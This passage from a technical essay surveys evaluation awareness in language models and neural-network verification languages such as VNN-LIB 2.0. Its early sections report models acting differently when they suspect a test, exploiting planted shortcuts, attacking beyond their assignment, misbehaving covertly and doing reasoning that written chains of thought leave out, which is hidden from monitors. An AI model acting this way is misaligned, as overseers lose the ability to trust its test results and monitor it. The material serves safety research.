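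Limits on a model's complexity can also restore identification, which Santos-Grueiro accepts for models too simple to represent their context. No known limit for large language models is tight enough to restore it.

### Different behaviour elsewhere, or different reasons

Suppose that in every test, a model refuses to help build a weapon. One worry is that it would help if it detected no sign of a test. This is a claim about behaviour, so if it is true, some conversation would reveal it, even if nobody has tried that conversation. Another worry, which no conversation could confirm, is that the model would refuse in every possible conversation, but only because some internal computation always predicts that an overseer is watching.

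The theorem concerns the first worry, because its third assumption requires two hypotheses that differ somewhere in their behaviour. Network A and its version with swapped hidden units are an example of the second. Only the second worry requires internal evidence. For the first, reading the internals is one option among several, such as building more realistic tests or sampling real use.

Two networks that behave the same but differ internally can start to behave differently after further training. Networks A and B agreed on every input in their scope until one further training step made them disagree. Similarly, a model that refuses for an odd reason may stop refusing after an update, so people who care only about behaviour still have some reason to care what causes it.

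### How often models mention a test

Most measurements of evaluation awareness count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning (its chain of thought) that it may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two such measurements for Astra, the company's most capable broadly released model when it came out in September 2026. In the first, the independent evaluator Apollo Research tested for strategic deception and sabotage in six environments. In the second, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of its coding agent Codex and had newer models produce the next turn with simulated tools.

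| Model and setting | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| Astra, same tests and effort | 41.1% |
| Astra, same tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| Astra, simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several models, the original coding tasks | 0.76% |

The last row comes from real work, so models occasionally suspect a test when there isn't one. Astra often suspected it was being tested, and Apollo had little time to test it. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

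The simulation is closer to random sampling from deployment, because the tasks were real. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 per cent fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still might. A judge model compared each simulated run with the original and mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. If it couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be 50 per cent.

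Other results are harder to interpret. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking problems with a planted, unauthorised shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was easy to recognise as a test and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs. OpenAI says this reasoning was largely about whether the task was intentionally impossible. Sol also reasoned about the planted shortcut but still attacked it, so suspecting a trap doesn't always lead to good behaviour.

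Recognising an evaluation might even make a model look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out attacks beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is much less alarming. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits.

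These are correlations between what a model writes and what it does. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported causal evidence from OpenAI's reasoning models of the time. Written reasoning in which a model recognised a test of alignment made covert misbehaviour less likely, and reasoning without that recognition made it more likely.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning is also output. If evaluators add it to the test record, they can distinguish some models whose final answers agree, but the theorem still applies to the longer record. How much the reasoning adds depends on how much of the relevant computation it contains.

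*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code, and made them answer without written reasoning. Inserting filler tokens, such as a list of animals, before the answer raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, although the filler was the same for every question and so contained nothing about the problem. With such filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without becoming less accurate on its main task.

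They don't claim that this would get past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour. Extra hidden work on the question doesn't account for the whole benefit, which remained in one multiplication test even when the filler positions had no access to the question. This suggests that extra tokens also help in some more mechanical way.

Astra gives more direct evidence about monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is generally shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often omits what a monitor would need. Astra also controls its written reasoning much better. When users asked for reasoning in a particular format, such as all lower case, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one case, Astra was asked not to reason about the question, and it described a sunlit desk and then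 answered correctly.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text. Monitors that read its reasoning still did much better than monitors that saw only its actions. The written reasoning therefore seems most reliable for tasks that the model can't do without writing things down, and noticing a test may not be such a task. Transformer, a news outlet, infers that Astra's true rate of awareness may be higher than the stated rate, since Astra puts less into words than its predecessors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's assessment of that model.

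Different measures can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than other recent Anthropic models, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seems confident that the Petri result is wrong.

### Reading and changing the internal signal

Even if a model notices a test without mentioning it, an evaluator may find a trace in its activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a trace in six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, they averaged the difference in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, which they used as a probe.

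Given a random pair of one real user conversation and one question from an honesty benchmark, the probe ranked the two correctly more than 70 per cent of the time at the best layer of every model, where guessing would give 50. The models hardly ever mentioned a test, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the benchmark showed no sign that it was aware of being tested. The probe did not predict which answers would show awareness. The correlation was always below 0.19 and mostly no better than that of a random direction.

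The probe shows that the activations contain information that helps separate the two kinds of prompt. But benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, and a direction that tracks those differences would separate them too. Heidari and colleagues also added the direction to the activations while the models were writing, which is called steering. Steering towards the "test" side raised the rating for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. So the direction can influence what models write about tests, but this result does not establish that it controls how they behave in them.

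Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that inhibit internal representations of evaluation awareness to examine the effect on behaviour. The company repeated the approach with later models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that inhibition in that model led to modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, notably cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from a system's operator, and had limited effects on other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. It also reports that awareness was detected from the model's internals in about 29 per cent of scenarios, and treats behaviour in the other 71 per cent as more reliable. That inference depends on how reliably the detector catches awareness when it is present.

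These experiments estimate how a model would behave in the same test if it were less inclined to treat it as a test, which outputs alone could not show. Anthropic gives two readings of the result for Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to assist with misuse in real deployment than its test results suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this in deployment, and the inhibition removed a useful safeguard. Both readings assume that the altered representation concerns tests. The first also assumes that the altered state resembles one the model would reach in deployment. Steering may instead produce a state that no real input produces, like the state (4, 3) in network A.

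Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tried to remove the signal during training by penalising models when a probe could detect it at a chosen layer. In some experiments, the unwanted behaviour and the probe's accuracy both decreased. In others, with models trained to write insecure code after a trigger, the behaviour decreased but the probe could still detect the signal. Even if the probe had failed, that wouldn't have proved the signal was gone, because a different kind of probe, or one at another layer, might have found it.

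Santos-Grueiro proposes adding activations to the test record. This helps when two hypotheses predict different activations on the tested inputs, but the proof of the theorem also applies to models that agree on both activations and outputs on those inputs. For example, if network A had a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x − 8), and output y = h1 + h2 + c·h3, every activation and output would be the same for c = 0 and c = 5 at all x up to 8. At x = 10 the activations would still agree, but the output would be 10 for c = 0 and 20 for c = 5. An evaluator who had tested only up to 8 could find the difference by reading the weight c, or by having a verifier check the formula "y is at most 10" for all x from −10 to 10.

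## Which languages can state constraints on hidden activations?

A language can state "y is at most 10" if it has a name for the output, but it needs names for the hidden units to state the exclusion property of network A, that h1 and h2 are never both positive. The standard query language for neural network verifiers had no names for hidden units until December 2025.

### Linear real arithmetic

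Most verifiers start from linear real arithmetic, whose variables stand for real numbers. A formula may multiply variables by constants, add the results, compare sums, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but it may not multiply two variables together. The exclusion property for network A therefore can't be written as "h1·h2 = 0". It can be written as "h1 ≤ 0 or h2 ≤ 0", which is equivalent because the network's activations are never negative.

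The formulas for ReLU units, shown earlier for h1, fit into this language because the graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Fixing which piece each unit is on leaves only linear inequalities, and standard methods can tell whether those have a solution. Trying every combination of pieces therefore always gives an answer in principle, but 300 units have 2^300 combinations, so practical verifiers try to rule out most of them together. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a verifier whose central component contains decision procedures for linear and piecewise-linear constraints. Linear arithmetic cannot express smooth activation functions or the products of activations in a transformer's attention layers.

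Verifiers search for violations of a property, so the user asserts its negation. According to *Verifying a specification*, from the higher-level specification language Vehicle, a verifier takes a query, which is a set of equalities and inequalities, and tries to find an input that satisfies all of them. Any solution is a counterexample to the property. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", there is no counterexample and the property holds.

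### VNN-LIB 1.0 and its missing names

VNN-LIB is the common language for neural network verification queries. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes it as part of a verification pipeline with more than a dozen verifiers, and the annual competition VNN-COMP has used it since its second edition. A separate file stores the network, normally in ONNX, a format that represents it as a graph. Each node in the graph is an operation that produces one or more tensors (arrays of numbers).

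In version 1.0, only a naming convention links a query to the network. Variables whose names begin with X are elements of the input, and those whose names begin with Y are elements of the output. A query can't refer to h1 because the convention assigns it no name.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems with version 1.0. The older version has no formal grammar, so developers wrote verifiers that accept incompatible variants. It also assumes a single network with one input and one output, provides no way to specify which kind of numbers the network uses, and does not formally define what a query means.

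Users worked around some of these limits by changing the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two examples from benchmark designers. One group wanted to compare a controller's output with a linear function of its input. The language couldn't express this, so they added a connection that carries the input values through to the output. Another group needed sines and cosines to state a power grid's constraints, so they built those functions into extra parts of the network.

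The same trick works for hidden activations. Exporting network A so that it returns the list (h1, h2, y) turns the hidden units into Y0 and Y1, so version 1.0 can express the exclusion property. Roy and colleagues object to a related workaround, merging several models into one, because the verifier then checks a different file from the one that is deployed. This problem seems smaller for an added output, which doesn't change the rest of the computation, but someone still has to make sure that the two files match.

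### The exclusion property in VNN-LIB 2.0

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia circulated a draft of version 2.0 in July 2025. Daggitt (2025), in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, already listed hidden layers among the additions. The final version followed on 14 December 2025. This is a complete query for the exclusion property:

```
(vnnlib-version <2.0>)

(declare-network A
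  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-hidden H real [2] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -10.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 10.0))
(assert (> H[0] 0.0))
(assert (> H[1] 0.0))
```

The declaration introduces an input of one number, a hidden tensor of two numbers and an output of one number. The quoted string "relu_out" is assumed to be the hidden tensor's name in the model file. Indices start at zero, so H[0] is h1 and H[1] is h2. The first two assertions give the scope, and the last two give the negated property.

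The user passes this query to a solver together with the model file for network A. No x is both positive and negative, so the correct answer is "unsatisfiable", and the property holds.

Small errors in the specification can change what the solver checks. With ≥ in place of > in the last two lines, the solver could return x = 3, because the state (3, 0) satisfies both conditions. If the user swapped −10 and 10 in the scope, no x would satisfy the first two assertions, so the solver would correctly report "unsatisfiable" whether or not the property that followed was true. Users can catch this second error by first running the scope on its own and checking that it has a solution.

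The answer also depends on the solver being right. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an "unsatisfiable" result without a proof has to be taken on trust. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, answers "unsatisfiable" based on sampled outputs, and its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. Ladner and colleagues name proofs of unsatisfiability as a longer-term goal for the competition.

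The grammar has "and", "or" and six comparisons, but no "not" and no "if". Users have to work out the negation by hand. To check the sign property, that h2 is positive exactly when x is negative, they would keep the scope and replace the last two assertions with the two ways in which the property can fail:

```
(assert (or (and (> H[1] 0.0) (>= X[0] 0.0))
            (and (<= H[1] 0.0) (< X[0] 0.0))))
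```

Each variable has a type. With the type "real", the solver may treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds. With a type such as float32, the query concerns the rounded numbers. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the language never converts between types.

### How a hidden variable gets its meaning

A VNN-LIB query depends on a file in another format, ONNX, which has no formal semantics and changes from release to release. Roy and colleagues therefore specify what they need from any model format and call it a network theory. It supplies the types of numbers, the tensors, the models, and a way to refer to the output of any node. It also determines when two models are isomorphic, which here means roughly that they have the same graph.

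For hidden activations, the important requirement is that the theory must assign to each node output of each model the function that computes it from the model's inputs. For the hidden tensor of network A, this function maps x to the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)).

This makes the meaning of a whole query easy to state. Let N be the network declarations, M the model files, and X a choice of values for all the declared inputs. Let Δ(N, M, X) be the resulting values of every declared variable, whether input, hidden or output. The query is true if

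there exists an X such that every assertion is true under Δ(N, M, X).

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the verifier searches only over inputs, and the network determines the hidden values from them. The state (4, 3) can therefore never appear as a counterexample, because no input to network A produces it. A verifier may allow such states in a rough intermediate calculation, but it can't correctly return one as an answer.

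The same definition makes some questions about internal states harder to ask. To find out what network A's last layer would output at (4, 3), a user would have to store that layer as a separate model whose inputs are h1 and h2. Asserting that H[0] is 4 and H[1] is 3 would not work, because that query is unsatisfiable.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the full standard in Agda, a programming language that checks definitions and proofs. This ensures that the syntax and meaning fit together. For example, every construct in the grammar must have a meaning. The Agda version could also help prove that a particular solver or compiler handles queries correctly. But it doesn't prove this about any existing solver, and it can't show that ONNX software computes the function that the network theory assigns to a model.

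### A property of the function or of the file?

In VNN-LIB 2.0, a network declaration is deliberately only an interface. It doesn't refer to a particular model file, and its input and output names don't have to match those in the file. Roy and colleagues argue that a query should constrain the mathematical function a network represents, not the details of its format. Users can then reorganise or re-export a model without rewriting their queries.

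A hidden declaration works against that aim because it contains the name of a tensor in the file. If a new export renames the tensor, the query no longer matches the model. But this failure is easy to notice because the type rules require the named tensor to exist and have the right shape.

Other changes are harder to notice. If someone swaps network A's hidden units but keeps the tensor's name, the query for the sign property becomes satisfiable, even though every output stays the same. If someone substitutes network B, the exclusion query also becomes satisfiable, for example at x = 4.

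No design could remove this dependence entirely, because the function alone doesn't determine whether either property holds. Users can keep a checksum of the model file with each hidden query to know which network the answer concerns.

### Several runs and several networks

Some properties concern more than one run. "Network A gives the same output for x and for −x" was an example that a monitor of single runs can't check. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the user declares the network twice and marks the second declaration "equal-to" the first. The user can also compare hidden activations between the runs. The following query concerns the claim that the first unit does at x what the second unit does at −x:

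```
(vnnlib-version <2.0>)

(declare-network A
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-hidden H real [2] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network Acopy
  (equal-to A)
  (declare-input  U real [1])
  (declare-hidden K real [2] "relu_out")
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (== (+ X[0] U[0]) 0.0))
(assert (!= H[0] K[1]))
```

The first assertion makes the two inputs opposites, and the second negates the claim. The query is unsatisfiable because h1 at x and h2 at −x both equal ReLU(x).

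"Equal-to" requires both declarations to use the same model file, even if two different files compute the same function. A solver can therefore reuse results about one copy, such as the range of a hidden unit, for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this reuse to save a lot of computation, and merging the copies into one model would have prevented it.

"Isomorphic-to" is for two models with the same graph but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Their number types may also differ, which is useful when one model is a compressed version of the other. Combined with hidden declarations, it could be used to check whether an update changed what a layer computes or only how later layers use it. In the earlier example of further training, one step changed only network A's output weights. If both versions receive the same input, "some hidden activation differs" has no solution,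 but "the outputs differ" has the solution x = 4, where the output changed from 4 to 4.016.

Comparing unit 1 across the two networks makes sense here because the second network was derived from the first. Two separately trained networks could have isomorphic graphs even if their corresponding units serve quite different functions.

### Vehicle and Socrates

VNN-LIB queries are unpleasant to write. *Verifying a specification* says they are low-level and often extremely large, and that a single property may need many of them, partly because many verifiers don't accept "or". Vehicle's compiler produces the queries from a more readable specification. Daggitt (2024) compares this with ordinary program verification, where compilers already translate rich specifications into simple queries for general-purpose solvers.

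In Vehicle, users can write "for all x" directly, and they can mention several networks or apply one network several times. A network is a function with a declared type. Vehicle's *Networks* gives the example

`myNetwork : Tensor Real [28, 28] -> Tensor Real [10]`

for a network that takes a grid of 28 by 28 numbers and returns ten numbers. The user supplies a model file only when compiling, so the same specification can serve for training, testing and verifying several candidate networks.

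Vehicle's network type has no place for hidden activations. To state the exclusion property, a user would declare network A as a function from one number to three and supply a model file whose outputs are h1, h2 and y. The specification does not depend on a particular file, but whoever exports the model has to put the right activations in the right positions. Vehicle therefore makes the logic of a property about hidden activations easier to write, but does little to link that property to the hidden units.

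The analysis platform Socrates adds probabilistic queries. One example is "If x is drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, then h2 is positive with probability at least 0.4", which is true because the probability is 0.5. A single input at which h2 is zero, such as x = 3, doesn't refute this statement. A checker therefore has to calculate or estimate how much of the input range has the property, instead of searching for one counterexample.

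Probabilistic statements suit learned features, which are often reliable but not perfect. But the specification must then include a probability distribution over inputs. Such a distribution is easy to write down when the input is a number between −10 and 10, but I don't see how anyone would write a convincing one for everything users may type into a language model.

The verifier NNV has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees for ordinary queries. Each query still concerns all inputs in the scope, and the uncertainty is about whether the verifier's answer is right.

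### What VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot say directly

VNN-LIB 2.0 has no direct way to state probabilities. Its single "there exists" also excludes statements that alternate between "for every" and "there exists", such as "for every value v from 0 to 10, some input makes h1 equal to v". A counterexample would be a value v that h1 never takes, and no single choice of inputs can confirm it because a solver would have to check all of them.

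Copies of the network can help express a statement when one of its quantifiers ranges over a short list. The statement that separated network A from network B was "some hidden unit is positive exactly when x is negative". It is false if every hidden unit breaks this rule at some input, which may differ between units. A user can therefore declare two copies of the network and assert that unit 1 breaks the rule in one and unit 2 breaks it in the other. This query is unsatisfiable for A, whose second unit never breaks the rule, and satisfiable for B. A layer of 4,096 units would require 4,096 copies.

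Properties that hold over time are similarly hard to state. A query can describe three steps of a recurrent network by declaring three copies of it, but it can't say that something holds at every step of a run of any length. Sometimes a property of a single step is enough for a proof by induction. The competition's "cersyve" benchmark, for neural networks in control systems, includes forward invariance, which requires that a system in a safe set of states is still in that set after the next step. If the system also starts in the set, it stays safe forever, although that inference is made outside the language. The same method could work for a hidden state if someone can find a suitable set.

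The language also has no terms for human concepts. It can express "H[1] is greater than 0.5", but not "the model believes that the statement is false". A query can feed hidden activations into a second declared network, such as a probe, but the language doesn't define what the probe's output means.

### Which verifiers accept hidden declarations?

Support for hidden declarations is optional. According to Roy and colleagues, a solver can adopt VNN-LIB 2.0 without handling hidden nodes, multiple networks or non-linear arithmetic, and can report its limits through a standard command. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, offered to help developers upgrade. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered verifier, queries its supported features and records the output, so users don't have to rely on the developers' descriptions.

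There is little public evidence so far that tools support queries about hidden nodes. None of the thirteen tool descriptions in the report on VNN-COMP 2026 mentions them. PyRAT, which came third, comes closest. Its team extended it to support VNN-LIB 2.0, citing multiple inputs, multiple networks and "more complex properties". Agate also reads version 2.0, but at the time of the competition it couldn't handle strict inequalities, so it would have failed on the exclusion query even if it supported hidden nodes. SobolBox accepts only version 1.0.

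The competition also gave developers little reason to support hidden declarations. All 24 benchmarks in its regular track came in both versions of the language, and none needed hidden declarations, because version 1.0 could express them all. A tool that didn't support a construct in version 2.0 could use version 1.0 instead. Only four benchmarks, all in the extended track, came in version 2.0 alone. They account for 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, and their names suggest that they involve non-linear arithmetic, isomorphic networks, monotonicity (which compares two runs) and multiple kinds of input.

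The mathematics is probably not the obstacle. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, routinely calculates bounds for intermediate layers, and Gopinath and colleagues proved claims about the fifth layer of a collision-avoidance network six years before the standard had a way to write them. The competition would need one further change. Its organisers check a counterexample by running the network on the submitted input and looking at the outputs, but for a hidden query they would also have to read the hidden tensor. Meanwhile, users can still apply these verifiers to an internal property by exporting the hidden activations as extra outputs.

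## Can a network's own activation patterns serve as specifications?

Even if a specification language can name hidden units, someone still has to decide what to require of them. Nobody knows what each unit in a trained image classifier is for, so several research groups derive the formulas from the network itself. They run it on many inputs, record which hidden units are on and which are off, and look for patterns that go with a particular output.

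The result is a rule such as "if these units are on and those are off, the network outputs 1". Such a rule is useful mainly because it doesn't describe the input. As Geng, Le and colleagues point out in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), defining the handwritten digit 1 by its pixels is no easier than directly writing a program to recognize it.

### Fixed units make a network linear

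An activation pattern requires some units to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. In network A, the pattern "h1 off, h2 on" holds exactly when x is negative, and the network then computes the linear function y = −x.

Suppose we want to check that y is at most 10 under this pattern. A solver has to find the largest value of −x for x between −10 and 0. (Including x = 0 adds only a boundary point.) This is a linear programme, the problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve very large ones. Here the maximum is 10, at x = −10, so the property holds. Network A has four complete patterns:

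| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 < x ≤ 10 | x | 10 |
| off | on | −10 ≤ x < 0 | −x | 10 |
| off | off | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | none | – | – |

Solving one linear programme for each row proves the property for the whole scope.

The same reasoning works layer by layer in a larger network. The first layer's ReLUs receive linear functions of the input. A unit that is on passes its number through and a unit that is off outputs zero, so the layer's outputs, and therefore the numbers the next layer receives, are also linear functions of the input. Each unit also adds one linear inequality, which requires the number it receives to be positive if the unit is on and at most zero if it is off. Gopinath and colleagues proved by induction in 2019 that the inputs satisfying all these inequalities form a convex region, meaning one that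 contains the straight line between any two of its points. Current verifiers rely on this fact. *E-Globe* (2026) treats verification as a search over on/off patterns, each of which restricts the inputs to a region with flat sides.

A complete pattern, which records every unit's state for one input, is easy to check, but Gopinath and colleagues note that perhaps only a few near-identical inputs share it. They therefore also looked for patterns at a single later layer, which can group inputs that look quite different but that the network treats alike. Suppose network A had a further hidden unit k = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 5). The pattern "k on" requires h1 + h2 > 5, which is one convex region of hidden activations but two separate ranges of inputs, below −5 and above 5. Checking a later-layer pattern takes more work because the pattern doesn't fix the states of earlier units, so the verifier has to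 consider both states of each.

### How Prophecy finds and proves a rule

Prophecy, which Gopinath and colleagues released in its current form in 2025, automates the search. The user supplies a trained network, a dataset, a layer and an output property, such as "the network answers 5". Prophecy runs the network on the data, records the layer's activations and labels each input by whether the output has the property. It then learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on single activations. Whenever a path through the tree leads only to training inputs with the same label, Prophecy turns the tests and results along that path into a rule. The original version tested only whether units were on or off, while the current one can also compare activations with other thresholds.

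Prophecy tests the rules on held-out data and sends the one that covers the most training inputs to the verifier Marabou. For each wrong answer, Marabou searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but makes the network give that answer.

The proof may cover far fewer inputs than the rule. Prophecy first tries the proof with every input value, and every activation at the chosen layer, restricted to the range found among the training inputs that meet the rule. If this fails, it fixes the layer's activations at those of one training input. If that also fails, it fixes the input too. This last attempt always succeeds, because it only checks that the network gives a known answer to a known input. Users therefore need to know which attempt succeeded.

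Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds on the first attempt. The rule covered 78 per cent of the held-out 5s, and the network correctly classified every held-out image that met it. However, the rule applies to a layer of ten units, one per digit, which appears to hold the output scores. It requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the score for every other digit except 9 to be no more than 1,778.3, so it comes close to restating that the network answers 5 when 5 has the highest score.

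A rule for the digit 2 used 15 of the 32 units in the preceding layer. It covered only 18 per cent of the held-out 2s. Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong answers but timed out on the other three, and the whole process took 20 minutes.

The results on CLIP, the image-and-caption model, were weaker still. The rule for errors described earlier had a 36 per cent success rate, hardly better than chance, because CLIP misclassified 33 per cent of the held-out images. Another rule, with six thresholds, was meant to identify correct classifications. It covered 277 of the 300 correctly classified training images and none of the misclassified ones. Of the 149 held-out images, 103 met the rule, and CLIP classified 69 of those (67.0 per cent) correctly. It classified 67.1 per cent of all the held-out images correctly, so meeting the rule was no evidence that CLIP was right.

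The likely explanation is overfitting, because a decision tree that can choose among 263,168 activations will easily find a few thresholds that separate 348 training images by chance. Gopinath and colleagues also tried rules that distinguish cars from trucks as well as right answers from wrong ones. The rule for correctly recognised cars was correct for 59 per cent of the held-out images that met it, whereas a rule that only recognised cars would have scored 70 per cent. These figures give little support to the researchers' claim that the CLIP rules show potential.

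### One pattern for a whole class

Prophecy can produce many rules for the same answer. Geng, Le and colleagues instead looked for a single pattern, across all layers, that most images of a class share. For each unit, they calculate the fraction of the class's training images that turn it on and compare it with a threshold set by δ, which is usually a little below 1. With δ = 0.99, the unit must be on if at least 99 per cent of the images turn it on, and off if at most 1 per cent do. Otherwise, the unit can be on or off.

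The tolerance of 1 per cent applies to each unit separately, but an image follows the pattern only if it agrees on every unit that the pattern mentions. With hundreds of units, the exceptions add up. Lowering δ brings in more units and makes the pattern stricter. The following totals, added up from the counts that Geng and colleagues give for each digit, are for 10,000 MNIST test images and a network with 256 units in each of four layers:

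| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that the network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 84 per cent follow this pattern. They also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at this setting. At δ = 1.00, they could construct an input that follows both patterns for any two digits.

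Most work on verifying image classifiers uses a small ball around a known image rather than a region defined by an activation pattern. The ball contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 2021 verification competition, the largest ε for MNIST was 0.05. Any two images of the same digit differ by more than that in at least one pixel, so a ball of this size around a training image contains none of the test images of that digit, whereas the activation-pattern regions contain 84 per cent of them.

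Patterns can also make larger balls verifiable. Geng and colleagues took seven images that the network misclassified after changes of at most 0.05 per pixel. When they considered only altered images that also followed the δ = 0.99 pattern for the correct digit, they could prove the right answer for all seven at ε = 0.05 and for six of them at ε = 0.3. This doesn't make the network harder to fool. The proofs succeed because they exclude the altered images that fooled it, which break the pattern, but an attacker can still use those images.

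The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. No usable pattern existed at δ = 1.00. At δ = 0.90, Marabou proved three of seven cases with ε = 0.12, ten times the usual size. Each proof ruled out only one wrong answer.

### Removing units that the proof doesn't need

The mined patterns include units that happen to agree across a class but don't affect the answer. Removing such a unit from the pattern lets more inputs match it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches for a minimal pattern, from which no other unit can be removed without making the rule false.

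Their most thorough method frees one unit at a time and runs the verifier again. If the rule still holds, the unit stays free. A faster method frees random groups of units. Another starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. If an adversarial example disagrees with the pattern on several units, the pattern has to keep at least one of them, or it would include the example. These are the results for the digit 0 on the four-layer MNIST network:

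| Method | Units in the pattern | Calls to the verifier | Test images of 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined with δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One unit at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

The shortest pattern might still contain unnecessary units, since Geng and colleagues kept a unit whenever the verifier took more than five minutes. The coverage figures also need some caution, because the mined pattern for the digit 1 covers 70 per cent of its test images here but 84 per cent in the 2022 paper, although both papers list the same network and δ.

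Geng and colleagues estimate that the region for the digit 0 grew by a factor of about 10^8. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so widening a box by only 2.4 per cent in each dimension multiplies its volume by the same amount. The rise in coverage from 71.5 to 98.8 per cent is easier to interpret.

For the drone collision-avoidance system, researchers could directly measure how much of a region was covered. In one type of head-on encounter, balls around three reference inputs covered 4.2 per cent of the region labelled "weak left", while a pattern mined from the same three inputs covered 10.6 per cent. Mining from the whole region raised this to 26.4 per cent. Removing unneeded units raised it to 32.4 per cent, which still left about two-thirds of the region outside the pattern.

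### Monitors that store patterns

A monitor can use patterns without any proof that they lead to a particular answer. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) store a set of on/off patterns for each class, recorded at a layer near the output from the training images that the network classifies correctly. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern isn't in that class's set.

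Exact matching produces many alarms, so they also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few units. For example, if the stored pattern is 001 and one difference is allowed, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. They tested this on an MNIST network that misclassified 1.19 per cent of its validation images, monitoring a layer of 40 units. The last column follows from their other figures:

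| Differences allowed | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

When the monitor allows more differences, it catches fewer errors, but a larger share of its alarms are correct. In a test on stop signs, exact matching raised an alarm on 33 per cent of images, and only a tenth of those alarms caught an error. Allowing three differences reduced alarms to 4.6 per cent of images, and just over half of those caught an error.

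Cheng and colleagues stress that their monitor's alarms are always genuine, but an alarm means only that no stored pattern is similar enough to the one the input produced. On MNIST, the network correctly classified at least two-thirds of the images that triggered alarms.

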